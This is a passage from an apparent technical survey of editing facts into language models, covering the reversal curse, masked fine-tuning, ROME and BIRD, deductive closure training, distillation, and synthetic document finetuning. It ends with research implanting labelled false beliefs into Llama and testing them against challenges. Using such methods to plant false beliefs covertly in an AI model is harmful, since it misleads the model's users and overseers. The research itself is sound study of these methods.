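Reverse training doubles the number of tokens to process. Golovneva and colleagues also used it to pretrain models with 1.4 billion weights. With the same total computation, the random-segment model averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for ordinary training on twice as much text. When both models had the same text, the reverse-trained one scored 1.3 points higher. The method also has a problem seen with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. A reversed biography puts the name last, after all the person's attributes,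 and the model could recover the name from several attributes together but almost never from a birth date alone.

**Masked fine-tuning** keeps the text in its normal order. Pan and colleagues give the model a copy of the passage with some tokens masked and train it to write out the full passage. For the Melbourne sentence, the loss now includes

−log p(Australia | The capital of ____ is Melbourne. The capital of).

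The model can copy the words left visible in the masked first version, so it mostly learns to predict the masked words. Each training step masks different words, so one sentence can teach the fact in both directions. The extra copy makes each example about twice as long. At test time, the model receives an ordinary question with no masked text.

The idea comes from diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order. The diffusion model LLaDA scored 91% on reversed questions after training on name-first celebrity facts without paraphrases. However, *DiffER*, by He, Wei and colleagues, found that diffusion models suffer from the reversal curse too, so filling in blanks isn't a complete cure. Earlier, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing text, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while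 Llama scored 0%. The paper's fine-tuning method, BICO, raised Llama's score by about 70 points. BICO changes how the model attends to text, whereas masked fine-tuning changes only the training examples.

The table gives Pan and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with the forward score before the reverse score. The celebrity column covers facts with the name first.

| Training | Celebrities | Biographies | Wikipedia articles |
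|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 38 / 28 |
| Ordinary, same-order paraphrases | 91 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 69 / 40 |
| Reverse training, names kept intact | 64 / 13 | 18 / 1 | 61 / 43 |
| Masked, no paraphrases | 66 / 95 | 97 / 60 | 98 / 93 |

These scores are somewhat generous because they measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's reply, and they come from the best point in each training run. Masked fine-tuning was still far ahead on reversed questions, and on the Wikipedia articles it also beat paraphrasing on forward ones.

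The comparison with reverse training is less reliable. Golovneva and colleagues got 89.7% and Pan and colleagues got 13% with the same kind of reversal on the same kind of fact. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Pan and colleagues also left random segments, the better version of the method, out of this comparison.

### What the model has to predict

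Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested masked fine-tuning on four benchmarks and then examined how it works. They compared it with ordinary next-token training and with masked language modelling, the older method used to train BERT, in which a model fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Every model trained on the test facts in one direction only and had to answer in the other.

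| Benchmark | Content | Ordinary | Masked fine-tuning | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | Symbols linked by 20 relations | Near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Nonsense Entities | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Fictional Celebrity | Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | Near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |
| Semantic Structure | A hierarchy of invented categories | Near 0% | Above 0% | Above 0% |

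In the Simple Reversal benchmark, ordinary training on 19,800 facts in both directions didn't teach the model to reverse the remaining 200. The paper describes most facts in every benchmark as appearing in both directions, but its appendix gives only 40% for Nonsense Entities and 50% for the celebrities.

The 45.0% is far below the scores of about 90% or more that Pan and colleagues reported for name-first celebrity facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a different model, Gemma 3 with four billion weights, and counted an answer only if it named the correct person, which is stricter than counting matching words. Their comparison between methods isn't perfectly matched, because they ran masked language modelling on a much smaller BERT model and ordinary training on a version of Gemma without instruction tuning.

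The next experiment restricted which words could be masked. In the Melbourne example, the first copy could still be "The capital of Australia is ____" but never "The capital of ____ is Melbourne". The model therefore always saw "Australia" before it had to write it, and never had to predict it from "Melbourne". Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on Simple Reversal, Nonsense Entities and the celebrities, for both masking methods. Seeing the two names together in a bidirectional context was therefore not enough for the model to learn the reverse direction.

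In a further experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same thing in the forward direction. They trained a masked language model on facts whose second entity was never masked. When they later asked for that entity, in the same order used in training, accuracy was 0%. This matters for fine-tuning methods that compute the loss only on the answer, such as Gangadhar and Stratos's, because the model isn't trained to produce the words of the question. Restoring the loss on the question wouldn't fix reversal, because "Australia" would still come before "Melbourne".

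### One stored fact or two

A model that passes both the forward and the reverse question might have stored one fact that it can use in either direction, or two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for evidence in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of the network that ROME edits. For 20 facts, they recorded the internal state just before the model gave the answer. They measured the cosine distance between states, which is small when two vectors point in similar directions. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse under both masking methods.

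Some distance between the two states is unavoidable, because the model is about to produce "Melbourne" in one and "Australia" in the other. The second test therefore checks whether a consistent step leads from a fact to its reverse, even if the two are far apart. If f is the state for a fact, r the state for its reverse, and g the state for some other fact, the test uses a linear classifier to try to distinguish f − r from f − g.

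After masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mostly confused them with steps to other facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries. They acknowledge that the evidence rules out only a simple linear link, so a nonlinear one could still exist. The distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by entity more strongly, but the classifier results suggest that masked language modelling does.

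Jeon and colleagues' theory of diffusion models is compatible with storing each fact as two separate entries, even though, under the theory, training on one word order strengthens something the other order can use. In their one-layer model, a visible word B adds α·Y(A, B) to the score for answer A, where α is the attention B receives and Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A, wherever B stands in the sentence. Training on "The capital of ____ is Melbourne" raises Y(Australia, Melbourne). "Melbourne is the capital of ____" uses the same number, so the answer carries over to the new word order. Naming Melbourne from Australia depends on a different number, Y(Melbourne, Australia).

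Models may not have to store a fact and its reverse separately. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that models trained from scratch on synthetic networks of relations can infer reverse facts they were not trained on. In those models, editing a fact also changed its reverse. These results don't show whether the same bilinear structure forms in models pretrained on ordinary text.

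### Locate-then-edit methods in reverse

Separate entries for the two directions would explain why a targeted edit works in only one. ROME writes the new value under a key computed from "Australia", so a prompt that contains only "Melbourne" doesn't retrieve it.

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with a benchmark called BAKE. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The reverse question is "What is the capital of England?", and the answer should change from London to Paris. BAKE includes only edits for which the unedited model ranked the old answer to the reverse question above the new one, so every method starts from a score of zero on these questions. This avoids the problem with the Melbourne edit, where the model might already rank the right country higher.

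The forward test and the reverse question both use CounterFact's rule, that the new answer must be more probable than the old one. BAKE also has yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of England is Paris. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Method | Forward | Reverse question | Reverse yes/no | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 97.7% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 32.7% |
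| MEMIT | 99.9% | 0.1% | 30.1% | 61.3% |
| ROME | 99.7% | 0.3% | 40.8% | 66.3% |
| BIRD | 99.9% | 0.3% | 42.7% | 64.3% |

The yes/no scores probably overstate what the models learned. The correct reply after an edit is always "yes", so a model that had only become more likely to say "yes" would also score higher.

BIRD is Ma and colleagues' own method. It borrows an old observation about word vectors, that the vector for an object is roughly the vector for its subject plus one for the relation. BIRD adds four terms to the loss L that ROME uses to find its value vector:

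L + α[L₁ + L₂ − β(L₃ + L₄)]

L₁ is the distance between the subject plus the relation and the new object, and L₂ is the distance between the new object plus the inverse relation and the subject. Minimizing them pulls the subject and the new object together in both directions. L₃ and L₄ are the same distances for the old object, but they are subtracted in the loss, so minimizing it pushes the subject and the old object apart.

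BIRD gained only two points over ROME on yes/no reverse questions and essentially nothing on open ones, though Ma and colleagues call the reverse results highly promising. The gain was probably small because BIRD changes the value but still stores it under the subject's key. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses this for diffusion models with an edit that installs keys from both sides of the statement. For an ordinary model, the simplest equivalent is a second edit for the reverse fact, as Meng and colleagues had already pointed out.

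### When the inverse has more than one answer

Two-way training can also suppress other correct answers. *The Trial* has one author, but Kafka wrote several books, so a model trained heavily to answer "Kafka wrote" with "*The Trial*" may stop mentioning *The Castle*. The Melbourne edit has the same problem, because Melbourne really is the capital of the state of Victoria. If training raises the probability of "Australia" after "Melbourne is the capital of" to 0.98, at most 0.02 remains for "Victoria".

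BAKE avoids this difficulty without measuring it. For relations whose inverse can have several answers, it uses only yes/no questions, such as whether Kafka wrote *The Trial*. Its specificity questions test other facts about the old object, such as whether Marseille is still in France after an edit that moves Paris from France to England. They don't test whether the new object keeps its other links, which an inverse statement is most likely to damage. Cohen and colleagues' preservation questions, which test whether a relation's other objects survive an edit, are closer to the test needed here.

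A model could also make the mistake of reversing the names without reversing the relation, inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are more dangerous than femp. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for this on Simple Reversal and Nonsense Entities by giving their successful models the false sentence without its last word, as in "glon are more dangerous than". The models completed it with the first entity from the original sentence, here "femp", 0% of the time, so they had learned more than a loose association between two names. The researchers didn't run this test on the celebrities or the category hierarchy, where a comparable false sentence is harder to construct.

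The wording of the Melbourne edit can reduce the risk. Training on "Melbourne is Australia's national capital" still teaches the model to produce "Australia" after "Melbourne", without affecting the sentence about Victoria. The training set can also include the Victoria sentence, so that the model continues to be trained on both answers.

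## Adding the fact's consequences to the training data

A training set can state the implanted fact that Melbourne is Australia's capital in thirty wordings and both directions without mentioning the Yarra, so the loss has no term for the river. The simplest remedy is to add the sentence "The Yarra runs through Australia's capital."

The model can write out the fact's consequences itself. Models that can't use a fact after fine-tuning can often use it when it is in the prompt, as Berglund and colleagues found with reversals. A model given "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" and asked for implications can recall that the Yarra runs through Melbourne and infer that it runs through the capital. Training on this output stores the inference in the weights, so the model no longer needs the fact in the prompt to make it.

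An edit has far more consequences than any training set can list, so the value of this approach depends on whether a model trained on some of them also learns others that are missing from the set.

### Deductive Closure Training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had Llama-2-7B write part of that closure and then train on it. The method, DCT for short, starts from a seed statement. One prompt asks the model for statements that the seed implies, and another asks for statements that contradict it. For the Melbourne edit, the model might write:

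- an implication, "The Yarra runs through Australia's capital"
- a contradiction, "Canberra is the capital of Australia"

DCT then decides which statements to treat as true. The model estimates the probability that each statement rⱼ has truth value tⱼ, by comparing how likely it finds the labels "true" and "false". An assignment T of truth values to all the statements scores

c(T) · Πⱼ p(tⱼ | rⱼ).

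The consistency function c(T) is 0 if T marks the seed true while marking an implication false or a contradiction true, and 1 otherwise. If T marks the seed false, the other statements can take any values. DCT keeps the assignment with the highest score.

Suppose the unedited model gives the seed a probability of 0.05, the implication 0.10 and the contradiction 0.95. These are four of the eight possible assignments:

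| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | c(T) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 1 | 0.00025 |
| True | False | True | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | True | 1 | 0.090 |
| False | False | True | 1 | 0.812 |

DCT would choose the last row and therefore reject the edit. This is right when the seed is one of the model's own claims and the aim is to correct its mistakes. In that setting, DCT raised accuracy at judging claims from 71.7% to 83.5%, but only to 77.5% without the consistency check.

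To edit a fact into a model with Deductive Closure Training (DCT), Akyürek and colleagues treat the fact, called the seed, as true. Any statement the seed implies must then be true and any that contradicts it false, whatever probabilities the model assigns them. DCT drops the contradictions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining statements.

For multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, the researchers also prompted the model to write related facts before implications. For the Melbourne edit, the model would first write that the Yarra runs through Melbourne, then that it runs through Australia's capital. The model turned each implication into a question and answer for training. The table gives accuracy on these questions. MeLLo is an editor that stores edits outside the model.

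| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| DCT, plain implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| DCT, implications using related facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Writing down related facts first helped at every batch size. The gains of tenfold or more at ten edits are less reliable than they look, because each run had only about 30 questions and fine-tuning scored 9.0% with 20 edits. In the single run with 1,000 edits, the best version of DCT beat MeLLo by four points. Contradictions among MQuAKE's edits probably lower every method's score on large batches.

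The prompt also helped DCT. Its worked example starts from the premise that Stephen Hawking was born in Russia and derives the capital and head of state of his home country. Many of MQuAKE's test questions are of this kind, so the generated data probably contained the answers to some of them.

DCT used a general prompt that contained no reversals, both for facts about celebrities and their parents and for Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The table lists accuracy in the training order first, then accuracy in the reverse order.

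| Training order | Fine-tuning | DCT | Facts for which the model wrote a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then parent | 95.3% / 2.2% | 87.9% / 48.3% | 22% |
| Person, then description | 83.7% / 3.7% | 81.3% / 10.7% | 6% |
| Description, then person | 99.7% / 3.0% | 99.7% / 15.7% | 43% |

The 10.7% is low because the model rarely wrote a sentence that started with the description. The 15.7% is probably low because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. The parents and children are real people, so Llama may already have known some of the pairs, which would help explain why accuracy is higher than the share of reversals in the data.

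Akyürek and colleagues did not test whether their edits changed answers to unrelated questions.

### Inferences across documents

DCT works from one statement at a time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also generated inferences that combine several training documents. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with two kinds of augmentation:

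- **Local augmentation** gives the model one sentence and asks for rephrasings and inferences. The prompt includes examples of reversal, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax".
- **Global augmentation** puts the whole training set in the prompt and asks what follows from one document, given all the others. If one document makes Melbourne the capital and another reports a new embassy in the capital, the model can write that the embassy is in Melbourne.

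Global augmentation takes a lot of compute because, if every prompt contains the whole training set, the number of tokens to process grows with the square of the number of documents.

On reversed questions about the invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning scored near zero. Putting the entire training set in the prompt gave an almost perfect score, and fine-tuning on augmented data came close to it. The local prompt had asked for the reversed sentences, so the high score after augmentation doesn't show that the model learned to reverse facts.

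The syllogism test gave the model pairs such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to rank "All troff are yomp" above five other statements about troff and yomp. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance, prompting did much better, and augmented fine-tuning did better still. All these tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which is easier than producing an answer freely.

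The hardest test used a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, described in 2,200 short articles. Augmentation helped with reversals and syllogisms, and even with rephrased training facts. It helped much less when the training set contained only one fact about a category, such as "gruds are abmes", and the model had to infer the rest, for example that gruds are rony because abmes are rony. Putting the articles in the prompt barely helped with these categories either. Augmentation depends on inferences the model can make from its prompt, so it adds little when the model fails to make them. The Melbourne edit also uses a single new sentence, but it should be easier because the model has already learned a great deal about Melbourne.

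Results also depend on how the augmented text is divided into training examples. If one example reads "The capital of Australia is Melbourne. Melbourne is Australia's capital," the model can copy the names in the second sentence from the first, so its loss there is already low and it learns little. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to "explaining away". Splitting augmented documents into single sentences, each a separate training example, consistently improved results on the hierarchy, but splitting the original articles sometimes made results worse.

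The researchers tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash and its smaller 8B version, and they didn't measure damage to other knowledge.

### Copying the model's behaviour with the fact in its prompt

Context distillation trains a model to reproduce the probabilities it would give to different continuations if the fact were in its prompt, whereas training on a written implication treats only one continuation as correct. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) used context distillation to teach models about new entities.

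They started with a one-sentence definition d and generated five continuations of it. A copy of the model, the teacher, read each continuation with the definition in front. The student read the continuation alone. For a continuation c with n tokens, in which the entity's name ends at token ℓ, the loss is

L = 1/(n − ℓ) · Σⱼ KL( p_teacher(· | d, c₁ … cⱼ₋₁) ‖ p_student(· | c₁ … cⱼ₋₁) ),

summed over the tokens after the name. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

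In the continuation "Australia's capital lies on the Yarra", the teacher and student predict much the same words up to "the", so those words cause almost no update. At the river's name, the teacher's most likely word is "Yarra" and the student's is "Molonglo", so the loss is large. The student also learns the teacher's uncertainty, so if the edit leads the teacher to give a consequence only a 60% probability, the student is trained towards 60%.

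One benchmark tests whether a model can make simple inferences from a definition. For example, after learning that *Dracula* is a horror series, the model should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared". The benchmark measures specificity as accuracy on similar questions about other entities.

| Training | GPT-Neo 1.3B: inference | Specificity | GPT-2 XL: inference | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
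| None | 34.1% | 34.1% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% | 62.9% | 24.1% |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8% | 32.6% | 58.2% | 31.4% |
| Distillation, GPT-3.5 continuations | 65.9% | 32.5% | 65.3% | 28.7% |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% | 64.1% | 32.9% |

Distillation's clearest advantage was in specificity. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, on harder sentences from Wikipedia. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity fell from 8.6 to 7.8 after distillation but rose to 9.0 after fine-tuning on the definition. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it from 8.6 to 7.2, so distillation achieved a little over half of that gain.

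The continuations mattered less than the definition. When the researchers used continuations written for other entities and put the right name in front, GPT-Neo's perplexity fell from 31.0 to 26.7, compared with 25.3 for the correct continuations. When they used the correct continuations but put another entity's definition in the teacher's prompt, perplexity rose to 33.6. Distillation can therefore pass on a fact through text that doesn't state the fact's consequences, which DCT cannot do.

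Distillation worked less well on false facts about familiar things. On 150 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, its edit success was 79.3%, and specificity on a stricter version of the benchmark's test fell from 53.7% to 22.8%. ROME reduced specificity further, to 13.8%, but its edit success was 100%. The Melbourne edit is more like these edits than like the definition of a new television series. Akyürek and colleagues also tried distillation on MQuAKE, where it did worse than fine-tuning on the same continuations, which scored only 3% to 4%.

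Later work distilled the model's answers to questions that require the new fact. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) first have Gemini 3 write a short story around each edit. If the edit makes Robert Sterling the head of McDonald's, the model being edited recalls the company's slogan and writes the question "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" The teacher answers with the story in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher with the story removed from its prompt 90% of the time.

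The table gives results for Qwen3-32B on realistic updates, such as new company heads, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Method | Multi-hop questions | Questions needing two or three new facts | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 15.6% | 85.9% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 36.5% | 88.4% |
| Distillation on direct questions | 88.7% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
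| Distillation on multi-hop questions | 93.8% | 71.9% | 90.4% |

On these updates, distillation made a larger difference than the multi-hop training questions that Gao and colleagues credit. Switching from fine-tuning to distillation added 26 points on questions that needed several new facts, while switching from direct to multi-hop training questions added nine. Multi-hop training questions mattered more for MQuAKE's counterfactual edits, where the full method improved multi-hop accuracy by about 90% over the best alternative. The full method's specificity on those edits was 83.3%, compared with 61.2% for distillation on direct questions.

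### Rewarding useful training text

DCT and the method from Lampinen and colleagues rely on fixed prompts, and the generator gets no feedback on whether its text is useful for training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) added that feedback with SEAL, which they tested on Qwen2.5-7B using passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD.

For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of implications. The researchers trained a separate LoRA copy on each set, repeated this with three random seeds, and asked every copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They kept the set that led to the highest accuracy for each passage, then fine-tuned the generator to write more text like it. Two rounds of this gave the following accuracies on new passages:

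| Prompt for the training text | Before reward training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Several rewritings of the passage | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

Training on the passage alone gave 33.5%, barely above the untrained model's 32.7%. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%, so reward training let a small model write training data as useful as GPT-4.1's. But asking the generator for a longer list, without reward training, worked even better than reward training with the original prompt.

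Training on rewritten passages scored higher than training on their implications, both before and after reward training. Most SQuAD questions are about things the passage states, so good restatements are enough to answer them, and the scores are little guide to performance on multi-hop questions. In principle, rewarding correct answers to multi-hop questions would favour training text that helps the model answer them.

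Computing the reward takes a lot of compute because each candidate text requires training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round requires 750 of these runs, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. SEAL also requires a set of questions for every passage used in reward training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) keeps the same setting but lets the model write its own instructions for generating the text.

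When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits one after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. They didn't test knowledge unrelated to the passages.

### Consequences that nobody wrote down

A model may score well on multi-hop questions because it has already trained on their answers. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, checked this with CaKE, a 2025 method in which another language model writes reasoning exercises for each edit. Shi separated questions with the implanted answer from bridge questions like the one about the river, where Melbourne is only a step toward the answer.

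The table covers three models with seven or eight billion weights, all answering without writing out their reasoning. The last column shows the share of previously correct answers about the same relation, such as other countries' capitals, that stayed correct.

| Training | All multi-hop questions | Bridge questions | Specificity, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 67–71% | 30% | 26–42% |
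| CaKE | 73–75% | 27–34% | 25–39% |
| Questions answered with the fact in the prompt | 70–75% | 34–38% | 33–43% |
| LEGIBLE | 79–83% | 62–71% | 46–66% |

CaKE's exercises raised the overall score but did not make the models consistently better at bridge questions. Shi traces the whole gain to questions whose answers were in the training text. Before editing, the same models correctly answered 51% to 54% of the matching bridge questions about their original facts, so they could make this kind of inference.

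Shi found the cause in the models' internal states. To answer the river question, a model has to represent "Australia's capital" as Melbourne early enough for later layers to look up the river. After training on paraphrases or CaKE's exercises, the state at that phrase was no closer to the new entity than before. When Shi replaced it with the unedited model's state on reading the new entity's name, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%.

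LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, trains for this directly. To the loss on the edit sentence and its paraphrases, it adds

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the edited model's state at the end of "the capital of Australia" and e is the unedited model's state at "Melbourne" in "This is about Melbourne". Another term keeps the states for other countries' capitals where they were. LEGIBLE uses no multi-hop training data, yet it did far better on bridge questions than the methods that did.

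These results are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' claim that models need practice in reasoning with a new fact. The third row of the table is Shi's version of their approach, which used about five questions per edit and much smaller models. Gao and colleagues also used background stories and trained on the teacher's full probabilities, so the comparison doesn't settle whether models need that practice.

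### Deciding which consequences follow

Before a model can train on an edit's consequences, someone has to decide what they are. Consider two things that are true of Australia today:

- p: Parliament meets in Canberra.
- q: Parliament meets in the national capital.

The Melbourne edit is compatible with either statement alone but not with both, so at least one of them has to change.

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) call the old knowledge that an edit leaves in place the "deduction anchor". The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor together with the edit. They prove that two common assumptions about the anchor fail for edits like this one. The first is that the anchor is empty. Nothing then follows except what the edit implies by itself, so p and q both survive and together contradict it. The second is that the anchor contains everything the edit doesn't directly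 contradict. This also keeps both p and q, since neither contradicts the edit alone.

Liu and colleagues expected contradictions to make language models less certain, although in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. They prompted models with statements such as "A is located near B", where A and B were cities in different countries, then asked which country A was in. The probability of the models' top answer fell, and it seemed to fall further in models that reasoned better. The experiment used prompts, so it doesn't measure how much certainty a model loses when its weights are edited.

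In DCT, the model that writes the implications also chooses the anchor. Akyürek and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that only 30% of the plain implications for MQuAKE strictly followed from the edit, while 78% were at least plausible. Of the implications using related facts, which gave better multi-hop scores, 36% strictly followed and 69% were at least plausible. One edit associated the American basketball player Chauncey Billups with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport, and the model generated the implication that he was born in Finland.

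Once such a statement is in the training set, it has as much weight in training as the edit itself. A model that learns that Billups was born in Finland may also change its answers about his nationality and first language. For the Melbourne edit, a generator might wrongly place Melbourne in the Australian Capital Territory, and training on that statement would damage the model's knowledge that the city is in Victoria. Errors would also accumulate if the model drew further implications from its own output, though DCT doesn't do this. If 78% of statements were plausible at each step, only about 61% would be plausible after two steps.

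Filtering removes valid statements along with invalid ones. In a separate check on DCT's fact-verification data, 74 of 100 generated statements were valid. Asking the model to verify each statement left 33, of which 27 were valid. This raised precision from 74% to 82% but discarded 47 valid statements.

Liu and colleagues propose describing an event instead of stating an isolated fact. The Melbourne edit could become "Parliament voted to move the capital to Melbourne but will meet in Canberra until its new building opens." This keeps p and gives up q for now. They removed CounterFact edits that could not plausibly happen and had GPT-3.5 write event descriptions for the remaining 15,157. Llama-2-7B-chat answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt contained the description than when it contained only the fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware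 Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead sorts an edit's neighbouring facts into those that should change and those that should stay. When a player changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team should change but the player's nationality should not.

An event description leaves many questions open, so Liu and colleagues also trained the model to recognize them. In their method, Self-Edit, the unedited model writes questions about the event and answers them with the description in its prompt. It should answer "I don't know" if the description doesn't settle the question. The researchers then train the model to recite the description and give the answer.

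After 100 edits, the model's text completions scored 0.50 for consistency with the event on an automatic grader, compared with 0.34 after fine-tuning on the descriptions alone. The study didn't test unrelated facts, but the model's score for natural-sounding text fell from 0.90 before editing to 0.81.

Self-Edit was much weaker on questions that the event didn't answer. The model recognized only 26% of them in text completion and 32% in question answering, and about seven in ten of its "I don't know" answers were to questions it should have answered. Mistakes in the generated data may partly explain this. In one sample event, the musician Toko Yasuda was a professional violinist until 2023, with no start date given. When asked how long she had played professionally, the unedited model wrote "10 years" as the answer to train on.

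## Fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents

Liu and colleagues replaced a bare fact with a few sentences about an event. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) starts from a longer description of a world where the fact is true. A language model writes tens of thousands of documents set in that world, and the model to be edited trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

For the Melbourne edit, the documents might include a removal firm's bid to move a ministry, a guide for newly posted diplomats and a news story about rents near the embassies. Many would mention the capital only in passing. Unlike a list of paraphrases or one-line implications, such a training set contains texts much like the diplomat's trip.

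Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined a pipeline that Anthropic had published in April 2025. It has five writing steps:

| Step | What the generating model writes | Example for the Melbourne edit |
|---|---|---|
| World description | Several paragraphs of background, supporting reasons and consequences | Parliament voted to leave Canberra, and the ministries and embassies followed |
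| Document types | A list of genres | News story, textbook chapter, academic paper |
| Document ideas | Specific documents of each type | A news story about rents near the new embassies |
| Documents | Full texts of about 500 tokens | The story itself |
| Revision | A critique and a corrected version | A version without a stray line that puts a ministry in Canberra |

The world description specifies details that a single sentence stating the fact would leave out. For example, one implanted fact was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. That might change the length of the year, so whoever writes the description has to decide whether it does.

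The researchers mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained on the mixture with LoRA, using the next-token loss. They also put a fixed marker, m, at the start of every synthetic document. For a document with tokens x₁ … xₙ, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | m, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The marker is part of the model's input, but the training loss has no term for predicting it. The marker is meant to stop the model from bringing up the fact everywhere.

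Generating 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, for each fact cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. Zhao and colleagues' models learned poorly from encyclopedia-style articles, but those articles came to perhaps 2,500 tokens per fact, one eight-thousandth as much text, so their poor result doesn't conflict with the success of SDF.

### SDF, prompting and AlphaEdit on the same facts

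Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts by how plausible each was before any editing.

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted to keep them) |
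| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The last category is a weak test of any method, because the unmodified Llama already gave many answers that agreed with these facts. One of the five facts the paper lists, an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened.

The researchers compared SDF with two alternatives, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and they kept the one that worked best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the world description into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit that replaced one object with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

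Three tests measured whether the model used a fact without being asked about it:

- **Downstream tasks** gave the model a job in which the fact mattered, such as writing code for a smart oven.
- **Causal questions** asked about a consequence, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment.
- **Fermi estimates** asked for a rough calculation, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

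Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply better fitted the implanted fact or the true one. The researchers dropped ambiguous replies, so the scores cover only those that clearly fitted one or the other.

Prompting and SDF did well on all three tests, though less well on downstream tasks involving egregious facts. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. One SDF model had been taught an invented effect, that traders unconsciously favour prices set by Fibonacci ratios. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, it built the effect into its code and cited its invented discoverer. The training documents contained no tasks in this format, so the model had applied the fact well beyond its training text.

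AlphaEdit's poor result is partly due to the kind of fact tested. The method links a subject to an object using the model's internal representation at the end of the subject, which also depends on everything earlier in the sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the state, year and topic fixes that, but ties the edit to those extra words. More rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The Melbourne edit suits AlphaEdit better than a story about a referendum because it is a single subject–relation–object statement. Even so, the earlier results on two-hop questions suggest AlphaEdit would still handle the fact's consequences poorly.

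### Facts under challenge

Prompting did as well as SDF until the researchers challenged the model's answers. In one test, they used a system prompt to tell the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and to have it answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked the model to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact for four turns.

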